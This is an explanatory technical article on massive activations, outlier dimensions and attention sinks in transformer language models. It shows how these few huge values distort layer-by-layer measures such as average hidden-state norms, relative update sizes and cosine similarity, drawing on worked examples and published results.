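# How massive activations, attention sinks and outlier dimensions distort layer-by-layer analyses of transformers

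## What outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks are

A transformer is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Researchers who study the inside of such a model often record its internal vectors after each layer, compute a summary such as their average length or similarity, and plot it against the layer number. Claims that the middle layers compress their input, or that late layers lose the meaning of individual words, are based on such plots.

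Most transformers contain a few internal values that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. These values occur in fixed coordinates, many of them at only a handful of tokens, and they can dominate an average or a sum of squares. A curve that seems to describe a whole layer may then reflect only two or three of its values. The terms "outlier dimensions" and "massive activations" refer to these values, and "attention sinks" refers to an attention pattern that often accompanies them, but the literature has not always distinguished the three terms.

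### The residual stream and its rescaled copy

For each token the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, with a fixed number of coordinates or dimensions: 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta on which much of this research relies. Each layer consists of two blocks. An attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Both add their output to the stream. Stacking the vectors of all $T$ tokens at one depth gives the hidden-state matrix $H$, with one row per token and one column per dimension. A single row is that token's hidden state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step from one block to the next in the Llama family as

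$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)),$$

where $F_i$ is the computation of block $i$. Because the blocks only add, whatever one of them writes stays in the stream until another adds its opposite. An early block can put a very large number into one token's row, and the number will remain there through most of the network's depth until a late block cancels it.

The blocks never read $H$ itself. Each receives a rescaled copy, and since the rescaling comes before the block, engineers call the design pre-norm. The usual rescaling, RMSNorm, divides a row $h$ of $d$ entries by the root mean square of those entries:

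$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Here $\lVert h \rVert$ is the norm, or length, of the row. Actual models also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which the formula omits because the next weight matrix can absorb it. RMSNorm rescales every row to length $\sqrt d$, whatever its original length. An analyst who measures $H$ directly therefore measures magnitudes that no block in the model receives.

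### A column, an entry, a row and a pattern of attention

An outlier dimension is a column of the hidden-state matrix whose values are far larger, or far more variable, across many tokens than those of other columns. Dettmers and colleagues found such columns in 2022 while compressing language models to 8-bit numbers, and proposed a criterion for identifying them. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later applied it. A dimension counts as an outlier if its magnitudes exceed 6.0 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 test sequences.

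A massive activation is a single entry in a model's hidden-state matrix, at one token and in one dimension. Sun, Chen and colleagues define it as an entry whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the matrix's median magnitude. They describe this definition as loose, and the word "around" leaves borderline cases to the analyst's judgment. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest magnitude is about 7,000 and the median is about 0.3. In LLaMA2-7B, they are about 2,600 and 0.2. For a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in LLaMA2-7B's hidden-state matrix are massive.

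A high-norm token is a row of the activation matrix with a very large norm. One massive entry is enough to produce such a norm, so tokens with massive activations are also high-norm tokens. Their large norm comes from one or two coordinates, and the rest of the row may look ordinary.

An attention sink is a pattern in the attention weights, not in the hidden-state matrix. These weights determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. In an attention sink, many tokens place a large share of their attention on the same token, regardless of its meaning.

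Outlier dimensions and massive activations occur in the same dimensions in some models but not in others. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them held a massive activation. The two do overlap in Qwen3-235B-A22B, a newer and much larger model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's first token has values above 1,000 in dimensions 1806 and 1423, and that dimension 1423 is also large at most other tokens. The paper calls this kind of dimension a residual sink. Leaving the first token out of an analysis of that model would remove the spike in dimension 1806, but dimension 1423 would still distort results for the other tokens.

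### What one entry does to a measurement

The following hidden-state matrix, with four tokens and five dimensions, is invented.

| | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.4 | 8 | −0.3 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Token 3 | −0.2 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Token 4 | 0.3 | 8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Dimension 2 is an outlier dimension. The 1,000 is a massive activation, more than 2,000 times the median magnitude. It makes token 1 a high-norm token, with a row of length 1,000 compared with about 7 to 9 for the other rows. We then compute the same measures again with an ordinary value, 0.4, in place of the 1,000.

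| Measure | With the 1,000 | With 0.4 in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Median magnitude | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Mean magnitude | 51.9 | 1.9 |
| Sum of squares | 1,000,260 | 261 |
| Dot product of tokens 1 and 2 | −328 | 72 |
| Cosine similarity of tokens 1 and 2 | −0.04 | 0.99 |

The median hardly changes, because it depends on the rank of the values and one extreme value shifts the ranks by a single place. The mean rises 27-fold. One entry out of twenty makes up 99.97% of the sum of squares, and norms, variances and singular values all depend on squares. The dot product changes sign because token 2 has a small −0.4 in dimension 4, and multiplying it by 1,000 gives −400, which far outweighs the contribution from the other dimensions. Cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both norms, falls from near its maximum to roughly zero.

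The 0.99 in the right-hand column is also suspect. It comes almost entirely from dimension 2, where both tokens have large values of the same sign. Without that dimension, the cosine is −0.23. An analyst who removed only the massive activation would therefore get a cosine distorted by dimension 2 instead.

### Measuring an attention sink

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in LLaMA2-7B. Each head computes a square table $A$ in which $A_{i,k}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $k$. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the weights in each row sum to one. An attention sink appears in this table as a vertical stripe of large weights.

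Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned the stripe into a number. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the score of token $k$ is the average weight it receives from all tokens that can see it:

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}^{l,h}.$$

They call it an importance score; "sink score" is a plainer name for the same thing. The sink rate is then the share of heads, across all $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, whose score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

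$$\text{sink rate of token } k = \frac{\text{number of heads } (l,h) \text{ with } \alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon}{L \times H}.$$

The usual setting is $\epsilon = 0.3$ with sequences of 64 tokens. If every token spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see, the first token would score about 0.07 at that length, so the threshold is roughly four times the even share. On ordinary text, Gu and colleagues measured a first-token sink rate of 99% in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL. They concede that the choice of 0.3 has no principled basis. The rate also tends to fall as sequences get longer, so comparisons between models need a fixed length. The exact threshold seems to matter less, since *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) repeated its main comparisons at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 and found the same overall trends.

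Other papers report similar-sounding figures that measure something else. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count a head if any token in the first half of the sequence passes the threshold, so their "sink ratio" can include sinks on a comma or a full stop. They also divide by $T$ for every token, which doesn't affect the first token's score but lowers the scores of later tokens, because fewer tokens can see them. A survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Attention Sink in Transformers*, also defines a sink as a token that receives more total attention than the average by a factor such as 1,000. Since each row of $A$ sums to one, the average total is exactly 1 and no token can receive more than $T$, so with that factor a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens cannot contain a sink.

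### How normalisation turns a spike into a sink

When one or two entries supply nearly all of a row's root mean square, dividing the row by it shrinks all the other entries to almost nothing. The large entries come out at moderate size, since no entry can exceed $\sqrt d$ after RMSNorm (64 in LLaMA2-7B). In the invented matrix, the 0.4 in dimension 1 of token 1 becomes 0.0009, while the 0.5 in the same dimension of token 2 becomes 0.12. The attention block therefore receives a sparse vector for token 1, with almost nothing in it except the spike.

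The vector is also nearly the same each time. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that the affected dimensions spike together and keep almost fixed ratios to one another. The magnitudes that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for LLaMA2-7B are consistent with this. Massive activations in that model occupy two dimensions at up to two tokens, and the four largest magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The first two and the last two both have a ratio of about 1.7 to 1, which suggests that each pair belongs to one token. If so, RMSNorm maps both tokens to a vector with magnitudes of about 55 and 33 in the same two dimensions, although one token's vector was about three times as long as the other's before normalization. The values also vary little from text to text. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. In the same model, Sun, Canziani and colleagues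 found that tokens with massive activations point in various directions before the block that writes the spikes and in nearly identical directions afterwards, with cosine similarities approaching 1.

From here the route to an attention sink is short. To decide how much token $i$ draws on token $k$, a head multiplies the normalised row of $i$ by one weight matrix to get a query, and the normalised row of $k$ by another, $W_K$, to get a key. The dot product of query and key, after scaling, is the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits of each row into positive weights that sum to one. If a normalised row $\tilde h$ is close to zero outside a small set $C$ of spike dimensions, its key is approximately

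$$k \approx \sum_{j \in C} \tilde h_j\, w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the $j$-th row of $W_K$. The key is a fixed mixture of a few fixed vectors, whatever the text. Training can then shape the queries of a head so that they lie closer to this one key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, and in many heads it does. Where the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, no sink forms.

In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token attracts attention because of its key's direction, not the size of its hidden state. Although the hidden state is huge, the key is much shorter than those of other tokens. Its cosine similarity with later queries is high enough to make the logit large anyway. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues report that most logits between ordinary tokens are negative, while those towards tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. Softmax turns a modest gap between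 logits into a large difference in attention weights. For example, if the sink had a logit of 1 and each of 63 other tokens had a logit of −4, the sink would receive 70% of the weight.

A head retrieves a third vector, the value, from each token, and the value vectors of sink tokens are also short. A head that sends most of its attention to the sink therefore adds little to the stream. In LLaMA2-7B it adds almost the same small vector at every token, and Sun, Chen and colleagues compare the effect to a constant bias term. A common explanation, which Su and colleagues review, is that the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head, so the head puts them on a token whose short value vector makes this harmless.

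### Which tokens are affected

In most models, the first token has massive activations whatever word it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of items had massive activations there, but the same items rarely had them at later positions. The items that lacked them at the first position were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data.

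These spikes arise at the first token because it has no predecessors. Each head therefore gives it a weight of 1 on itself, which reduces the attention block to one fixed linear map. In the early layers that map pushes almost any word towards a particular direction $s$, and an early feed-forward block then amplifies the component along $s$. For an affected dimension, the feed-forward block's output is approximately $\lambda\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2$ with a very large $\lambda$. All affected dimensions share nearly the same $s$ and differ in $\lambda$, so they spike together and in fixed proportions. Later tokens also attend to their predecessors, and the resulting mixture mostly does not align with $s$. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) traced much the same process in LLaMA3.1-8B in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* and found it complete within two layers. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* reports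 an intervention that also supports this account. Forcing a token in the middle of a text to attend only to itself raised its sink rate in all five models tested. At positions 8 and 32 the rate reached between 0.47 and 0.85 in four of the models, but the effect was far weaker in the fifth.

Some delimiters, such as full stops and line breaks, also develop massive activations because early heads direct much of the delimiter's attention back to itself, which leaves it nearly as isolated as a first token. The affected tokens vary between models. In the survey by Sun, Chen and colleagues, massive activations occur only at the first token in LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, and in LLaMA2-7B also at the first full stop or line break. In Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and LLaMA2-70B, they also occur at other delimiters and at words with little content, such as "and" or "of".

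The rule about the first token can fail when the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token is missing. Many models place this special marker before every text, but analysts sometimes leave it out. Peng and colleagues measured the sink rate at the first position with and without it. Removing the marker lowered the rate only from 94% to 89% in LLaMA3.1-8B, with the whole loss in the first two layers, but from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B-v0.3. They attribute the difference to Mistral's training with a sliding window, in which the start of a long text drops out of view, so the model learned to rely on the marker and never on the position. Two analysts who run the same Mistral model on the same text may therefore see quite different attention patterns if only one of them includes the marker.

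Massive activations and attention sinks usually fall on the same tokens, but each can occur without the other. When Gu and colleagues fed unmodified LLaMA and Mistral models a single token repeated 64 times, every copy had massive activations, but the sink rate dropped to zero. These models encode only relative positions, so all the copies have identical hidden states and attention spreads across them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with altered normalisation that kept the sinks but lost most of the massive activations. Outlier dimensions can occur without either, as Qiu and colleagues found in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI whose design leaves real tokens with neither sinks nor massive activations.

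### Where the names come from

Researchers observed these phenomena before naming them. By 2019, Clark and colleagues and Kovaleva and colleagues had separately noticed that heads in BERT, Google's 2018 language model, put much of their attention on the separator marker between sentences. In 2021 Kovaleva's group described outlier dimensions in models of BERT's size. The same year, Timkey and van Schijndel reported values of up to 3,000 in GPT-2 and showed that a few "rogue dimensions" dominated standard measures of similarity. In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues described "outlier features" that interfere with compression. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023, after finding that large language models give most of their attention to the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues named massive activations in 2024 and said they were distinct from the outlier features of 2022.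 Usage is still inconsistent, and "outlier" can mean either a column or an entry. Sun, Canziani and colleagues credit Dettmers's group with first identifying massive activations, and they trace attention sinks back to the outlier dimensions of 2021.

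## Hidden-state norms by layer

The norm curve is the simplest way to profile a network by depth. An analyst records each token's hidden state after every layer, averages the norms over all tokens and plots the average against the layer number. In most pre-norm models the curve rises sharply within the first few layers, stays almost flat through the middle and drops sharply shortbefore the output. Nearly all of this shape comes from the tokens that carry massive activations, often only the first token. The norms of ordinary tokens mostly grow slowly with depth, for a different reason.

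### Rise, plateau and fall

Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted the three largest magnitudes in the hidden states after every block of LLaMA2-7B and Qwen3-8B. Until a certain early block, the tokens that later spike look like any others. That block increases a few of their entries by orders of magnitude. The entries stay large through most of the network, then abruptly return to the normal range near the end. They account for almost all of their row's norm, so the first token's norm rises and falls with them. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest magnitudes from the previous section, 2,622 and 1,547, give a norm of about 3,040 if they belong to the same token.

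The table below lists the step-up blocks, which write the spike, and the step-down blocks, which cancel it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks, with odd numbers for attention and even numbers for feed-forward. The brackets give the corresponding layers, calculated from the block numbers.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
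|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 (layer 2) | 62 (layer 31) |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 (layer 4) | 78, 79 (layers 39, 40) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 (layers 4, 5) | 54, 55 (layers 27, 28) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 (layer 5) | 90, 92, 94, 95 (layers 45 to 48) |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 (layer 7) | 70, 72 (layers 35, 36) |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 (layer 7) | 79 (layer 40) |

In LLaMA3-8B the step-down block is number 64, the last in the model, so its norm curve falls only at the final point of the plot. Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block, but attention blocks contribute to the cancellation in LLaMA2-13B and both Qwen2.5 models, and a single attention block does all of it in Qwen3-14B.

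### How a feed-forward block writes the spike

The feed-forward block in these models multiplies the normalised row $\tilde h$ by two matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. It passes the first product through a function called SiLU, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and maps the outcome back to the width of the stream with a third matrix:

$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

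SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so it acts as a gate on each intermediate entry. The previous section gave the result for a spike dimension as a large constant times a squared projection. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reach this result in three steps, which they work out on LLaMA2-7B.

Across 1,024 random web sentences, SiLU barely changed the direction or length of the gate vector for tokens about to spike. In this near-identity regime, SiLU can be left out of the formula.

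What remains is a product of two linear functions of $\tilde h$, which is quadratic. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, the output in dimension $k$ is

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(g_i^\top \tilde h)(u_i^\top \tilde h) = \tilde h^\top U_k\, \tilde h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\, g_i u_i^\top .$$

Most dimensions have a $U_k$ of modest size. The spike dimensions, which are 788, 1384 and 4062 in LLaMA3-8B, have a very large $U_k$, but only in the step-up and step-down blocks.

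The last step concerns direction. The value of $\tilde h^\top U_k \tilde h$ depends only on the symmetric part of $U_k$, and in spike dimensions a single eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of that part exceeds all the others by orders of magnitude. Its eigenvector is the shared direction $s$ from the previous section. Because $\tilde h$ always has length $\sqrt d$, the output reduces to

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta,$$

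where $\theta$ is the angle between $\tilde h$ and $s$. (The paper prints $\sqrt d\cos\theta$ at this point, without the squares that its preceding line requires.) With $d = 4{,}096$ and an invented $\lambda_k = 1$, a token at cosine 0.8 to $s$ would receive 2,621 in that dimension, while a token at cosine 0.05 would receive 10. Squaring therefore separates a few well-aligned tokens from all the rest.

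The single direction comes from the weights. In the spike dimensions, $W_{\text{down}}$ has abnormally large entries for certain $i$, and for those $i$ the rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly parallel. If $u_i = c\,g_i$, the product of $g_i^\top\tilde h$ and $u_i^\top\tilde h$ is $c\,(g_i^\top\tilde h)^2$, which depends on $\tilde h$ only through its projection onto $g_i$.

### Why the spike persists and how late blocks cancel it

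Blocks only add to the residual stream, so the spike persists without each block having to renew it. The middle blocks typically add values to the spike dimensions that are two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the spike.

In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) removed the residual connections from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model and from GPT-2. The large values in the middle layers disappeared, while those near the beginning and the end remained. This supports the view that the middle layers only pass the large values along. It provides little evidence about what those values do, because a transformer without residual connections can hardly work as a language model.

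Raman and colleagues also listed the early and late values in the same dimension at the first token. The last column below shows their sum.

| Model | Dimension | Early value | Late values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 788 | −300.5 | 299.75 | −0.75 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 1384 | −274.75 | 273.5 | −1.25 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4743 | −1,211 | 414.75 and 824 | 27.75 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 588 | −328.25 | 249.5 | −78.75 |
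| Qwen2.5-7B | 458 | −9,057 | 9,178 and 2,688 | 2,809 |

The first two dimensions are among the three that Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in LLaMA3-8B, and the cancellation in both is almost exact. In LLaMA2-13B the cancellation takes two layers, which matches its two step-down blocks. The large surplus in Qwen2.5-7B may come from the second step-up block, since the table counts only one early value per dimension. In LLaMA3.2-3B about a quarter of the spike remains, so an analyst should not assume that the final hidden states are free of it.

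To cancel a vector $v$, a late block must add $-v$ at the right length, but RMSNorm removes information about that length from the block's input. The step-down block can still cancel a spike because the spike's size hardly varies, so the block can add a fixed vector of opposite sign whenever it receives the spike's usual sparse input. A feed-forward block can produce this vector through the same kind of quadratic form with the sign of $\lambda_k$ reversed. An attention block can produce it at the first token, where the block acts as a fixed linear map.

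### A single layer or a single channel

Two other 2026 papers locate the origin of the spike more narrowly. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace it to one "massive emergence layer" per model and examine layer 7 of Qwen3-4B in detail. Before that layer, RMSNorm's outputs for the first token and the other tokens are similar in length, but at layer 7 the first token's output is much longer. Without learned gains, RMSNorm would make all outputs equally long, so the difference must come from the gains. The first token has most of its weight in dimensions with large gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies this output, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the block is the main cause of the spike, while the gains regulate its size. In the middle layers that follow, the first token's norm and direction stay almost constant, even across inputs from different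 tasks.

In most models in the table above, the spike arises in a single layer. Qwen2.5-7B, however, has step-up blocks in two consecutive layers. In Gemma-2-2B, which normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, the spike builds up gradually over all the layers.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, attribute the spike to one entry of the feed-forward block's input. They fed LLaMA3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens without a BOS token. In one sequence, the first token's normalised input to the second layer's feed-forward block had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 and magnitudes below 2 in all other dimensions. The four later tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.1 in dimension 894.

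To test whether this entry matters, Mao and colleagues replaced the input with random numbers from a heavy-tailed distribution. The block produced massive activations whenever they swapped the largest number into dimension 894, but not when they swapped it into dimension 0 or 1742. When they used distributions with heavier tails, which produce larger maxima, the largest output rose from about 40 to about 400.

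Their derivation lets the value $x$ of one input dimension grow while the others stay fixed. The output then approaches

$$x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j,$$

where $\omega_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha_j$ is a product of weights. For positive $x$, $\alpha_j$ is zero unless the gate weight from the chosen dimension to the intermediate entry $j$ is positive. In LLaMA3.2-1B, column 1417 holds 99.98% of the total of the squared $\alpha_j$ for dimension 894, and no other input dimension is as concentrated. That column has the shape of a massive activation, with a few huge entries, and the block in effect adds a multiple of it to the stream.

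Mao and colleagues dispute the near-identity step in the earlier derivation. For six models, they computed the cosine similarity between the gate vector before and after SiLU, and the ratio of the two vectors' lengths. Both values would be 1 if SiLU changed nothing. Their layer numbers start at 0, while those in the table start at 1.

| Model | Layer that writes the spike | Gating dimension and sign | SiLU cosine | SiLU length ratio |
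|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 310, positive | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717, positive | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 2 | 894, positive | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2, negative | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626, negative | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395, negative | 0.23 | 0.16 |

By this measure, the approximation holds reasonably well for LLaMA2-7B, the model on which Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked it out, but fails badly for two of the Qwen models. These failures do not refute the quadratic form, because the cosine covers thousands of intermediate entries, while the spike depends on one to three columns of $W_{\text{down}}$. SiLU can shut off most entries and still pass the decisive ones almost unchanged, and the formula with $\alpha_j$ describes that case.

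The two derivations make different predictions for a reversed input. A pure quadratic form gives the same output for $\tilde h$ and $-\tilde h$. Mao and colleagues overwrote dimension 894 of the first token with chosen values and found massive activations at +25 but none at −25, so the gate matters. The same experiment also weakens their claim that one dimension controls the spike. The attention sink on the first token kept its full strength for every value from −2.5 upwards, and they report massive activations over that range too. Ordinary tokens have values around 0 or 1 in dimension 894, so if the spike survives at those values, the rest of the first token's row must be enough to trigger it. A large value in dimension 894 would then be sufficient for a spike but not necessary. Mao and colleagues concede that in a few models the effect spans several dimensions or columns.

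The three accounts are compatible if they describe successive stages of one computation. Attention and the learned gains first make one direction of the first token's row stand out, which in some models is almost a single dimension. The feed-forward block then squares the projection on that direction. This is an inference, because the detailed case studies used different models (LLaMA2-7B, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA3.2-1B).

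### What the spike does to an average norm

Take a text of 100 tokens in which the first token has norm 10,000 and the other 99 have norm 10. The first figure is realistic: the two largest early values that Raman and colleagues list for Qwen2.5-7B, 9,057 and 5,757, already give a norm of about 10,700. The mean norm in the example is

$$\frac{10{,}000 + 99\times 10}{100} = 109.9,$$

and the median is 10. Now a late block cancels the spike and the first token returns to norm 10. The mean falls elevenfold, from about 110 to 10, although 99 of the 100 tokens have not changed at all. The median stays at 10 throughout. An analyst who averages squared norms and takes the root gets a still steeper drop, from 1,000 to 10.

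The height of the plateau also depends on the length of the text. With the same norms, the mean is 1,009 for a text of 10 tokens and 20 for a text of 1,000 tokens. Two analysts could report averages for the same layer of the same model that differ by a factor of 50, only because one used short prompts. Both curves would rise and fall at the same layers and correctly show which layers write and cancel the spike, but neither would show how strongly the layer represents its text.

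### The slow growth of ordinary tokens

Hidden-state norms still change with depth when the first token is left out. In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, the norms of the remaining tokens grow by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, nearly a fivefold increase in total. On a logarithmic axis, they form an almost straight upward line. The first token, a special marker, has much larger norms, which rise steeply, level off and dip near the end. Norms also grow exponentially over many layers in many other models, but in some models from the research group EleutherAI they decrease in the later layers.

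The norm would grow even if each block added a vector of the same length in a random direction. The squares of the lengths would add up, so after $l$ blocks the norm would be proportional to $\sqrt l$. The norm in GPT2-XL grows faster because the model's weights get larger with depth. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs of its feed-forward blocks for random inputs of equal size grow at about the same rate as the stream. A plausible reason is that each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, which lacks the original length, so it can rarely erase old content but can always outweigh it by adding a longer vector. The spike is an exception because its length is predictable enough for a block to erase it.

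Large norms also do little harm in a pre-norm model's forward pass but matter in the backward pass, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes in its study of spikes during training. RMSNorm's output does not depend on the length of a row $h$, but its sensitivity to a change in the row is proportional to $1/\lVert h\rVert$. A long row therefore weakens the gradient that flows back through the normalisation to earlier blocks.

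Estimates of the growth vary widely. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that norms often grow by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers, whereas in GPT2-XL they grow fivefold over 36 layers. These figures are hard to compare without knowing whether the average includes the first token and whether the last measured layer comes before or after the step-down block.

### The size of an update relative to the stream

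Many claims that a layer contributes little rest on a ratio. If $h$ is the stream before a layer and $\Delta$ is the sum of what its two blocks add, the relative update is

$$r = \frac{\lVert \Delta\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The ratio $r$ makes sense as a measure because later blocks receive only the direction of the stream, and an update at right angles to $h$ turns that direction by an angle whose tangent is $r$. An update of norm 5 turns an ordinary token of norm 10 by 27 degrees, but a first token of norm 3,000 by only 0.1 degrees. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) calls pre-norm an "implicit inhibitor" because a layer may compute a sizeable update that has almost no effect on a long stream. The ratio can mislead when the update is parallel to the stream, because such an update changes the length of $h$ without turning it.

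The ratio and the growth of the norm are connected. With $c$ as the cosine between $\Delta$ and $h$,

$$\frac{\lVert h+\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2} = 1 + 2rc + r^2.$$

Growth of 4.5% per layer thus requires an $r$ of at least 0.045, which is enough only if the update points exactly along the stream. An update at right angles to the stream needs an $r$ of 0.30. $r$ can therefore stay constant as the stream grows, provided that the updates grow too. If they do not, $r$ falls. In the random-direction example above, which describes an untrained network, $r$ falls as $1/\sqrt l$, to about 0.32 at the tenth block and 0.10 at the hundredth.

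Spikes distort the ratio differently depending on how it is averaged. Suppose again that 99 ordinary tokens have norm 10 and that every layer adds an update of norm 5, which changes their direction but not their norm. The first token starts at norm 10, jumps to 10,000, receives ordinary updates of norm 5 while its norm stays near 10,000, and then returns to 10.

| Layer | Mean of the tokens' ratios | Mean update divided by mean norm | Median ratio |
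|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the spike | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0.50 |
| On the plateau | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Cancels the spike | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

All three layers have the same relative effect on the 99 ordinary tokens. Dividing the average update norm by the average hidden-state norm makes the plateau layers look about eleven times weaker than they are for those tokens, and the cancelling layer about twice as strong. Averaging the ratios token by token avoids both errors, because the first token contributes only one value near 0 or near 1. But at the layer that writes the spike, the first token's ratio is 1,000, which inflates the average. The median ratio is unaffected at every layer.

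Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) report the best-known result with this measure in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They averaged the per-token ratios in LLaMA3.1-70B over ten grade-school maths problems. The relative update stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for the attention blocks, and rose again in the last few layers.

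Massive activations are unlikely to have caused that drop. With token-by-token averaging, one spiked token among a hundred can lower the mean by only about 1%. If this model resembles the smaller LLaMA models, the norm of such a token would also be at its plateau both before and after the middle layers. Csordás and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the norm of the stream, which grows quickly with depth while the outputs of the blocks grow more slowly. They add that training could offset this with larger weights in later layers, but that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages it. None of this explains why the drop is abrupt, since accumulation alone would produce a gradual decline. The cosine between update and stream goes from mostly negative to positive at the same depth, which suggests a real change in what the layers do.

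A layer that makes a small relative update can still be important. Csordás and colleagues also skipped each layer in turn. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the computations of later layers only weakly and had little effect on predictions for later tokens, but late layers were about as important as early ones for the prediction at the current token. They conclude that layers in the second half mostly refine the current prediction and work largely independently of one another.

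In these skipping experiments, Csordás and colleagues report the largest relative change over all tokens and several prompts for each pair of layers, so one token can determine the result. Skipping the layer that produces the spike would change the first token's input to every later layer, so that layer would seem to influence all of them even if ordinary tokens hardly changed. This should affect only one or two early layers, and it could not explain the weak influence of the network's entire second half.

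Evidence on whether models use more layers for harder problems is mixed. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of it. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tracked the same ratio in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and LLaMA models with up to 14 billion parameters, but based their main conclusions on other methods. They gave the models short family stories and asked how two people were related, which required combining up to ten relations. Some of the larger models reached plausible answers several layers earlier on easy stories than on hard ones. Curth and colleagues also replaced single hidden states with those from a slightly altered story to see at which layers information moves between tokens. Longer chains of relations generally involved more layers. They call the evidence for pretrained models limited, but it concerns how layers change the answer,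 which the length of an update relative to the stream cannot show.

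## The apparent loss of word meaning in late layers

The invented matrix in the first section showed that outliers can also distort cosine similarity, even though it does not depend on the lengths of hidden states. Analysts use cosine similarity to measure how well each layer represents word meaning. If "car" is closer to "automobile" than to "banana" at some layer, that layer presumably holds information about what the words mean. In several widely studied models, this information seemed to fade towards the output, but one to five outlier dimensions account for most of the apparent loss.

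### The evidence for a loss

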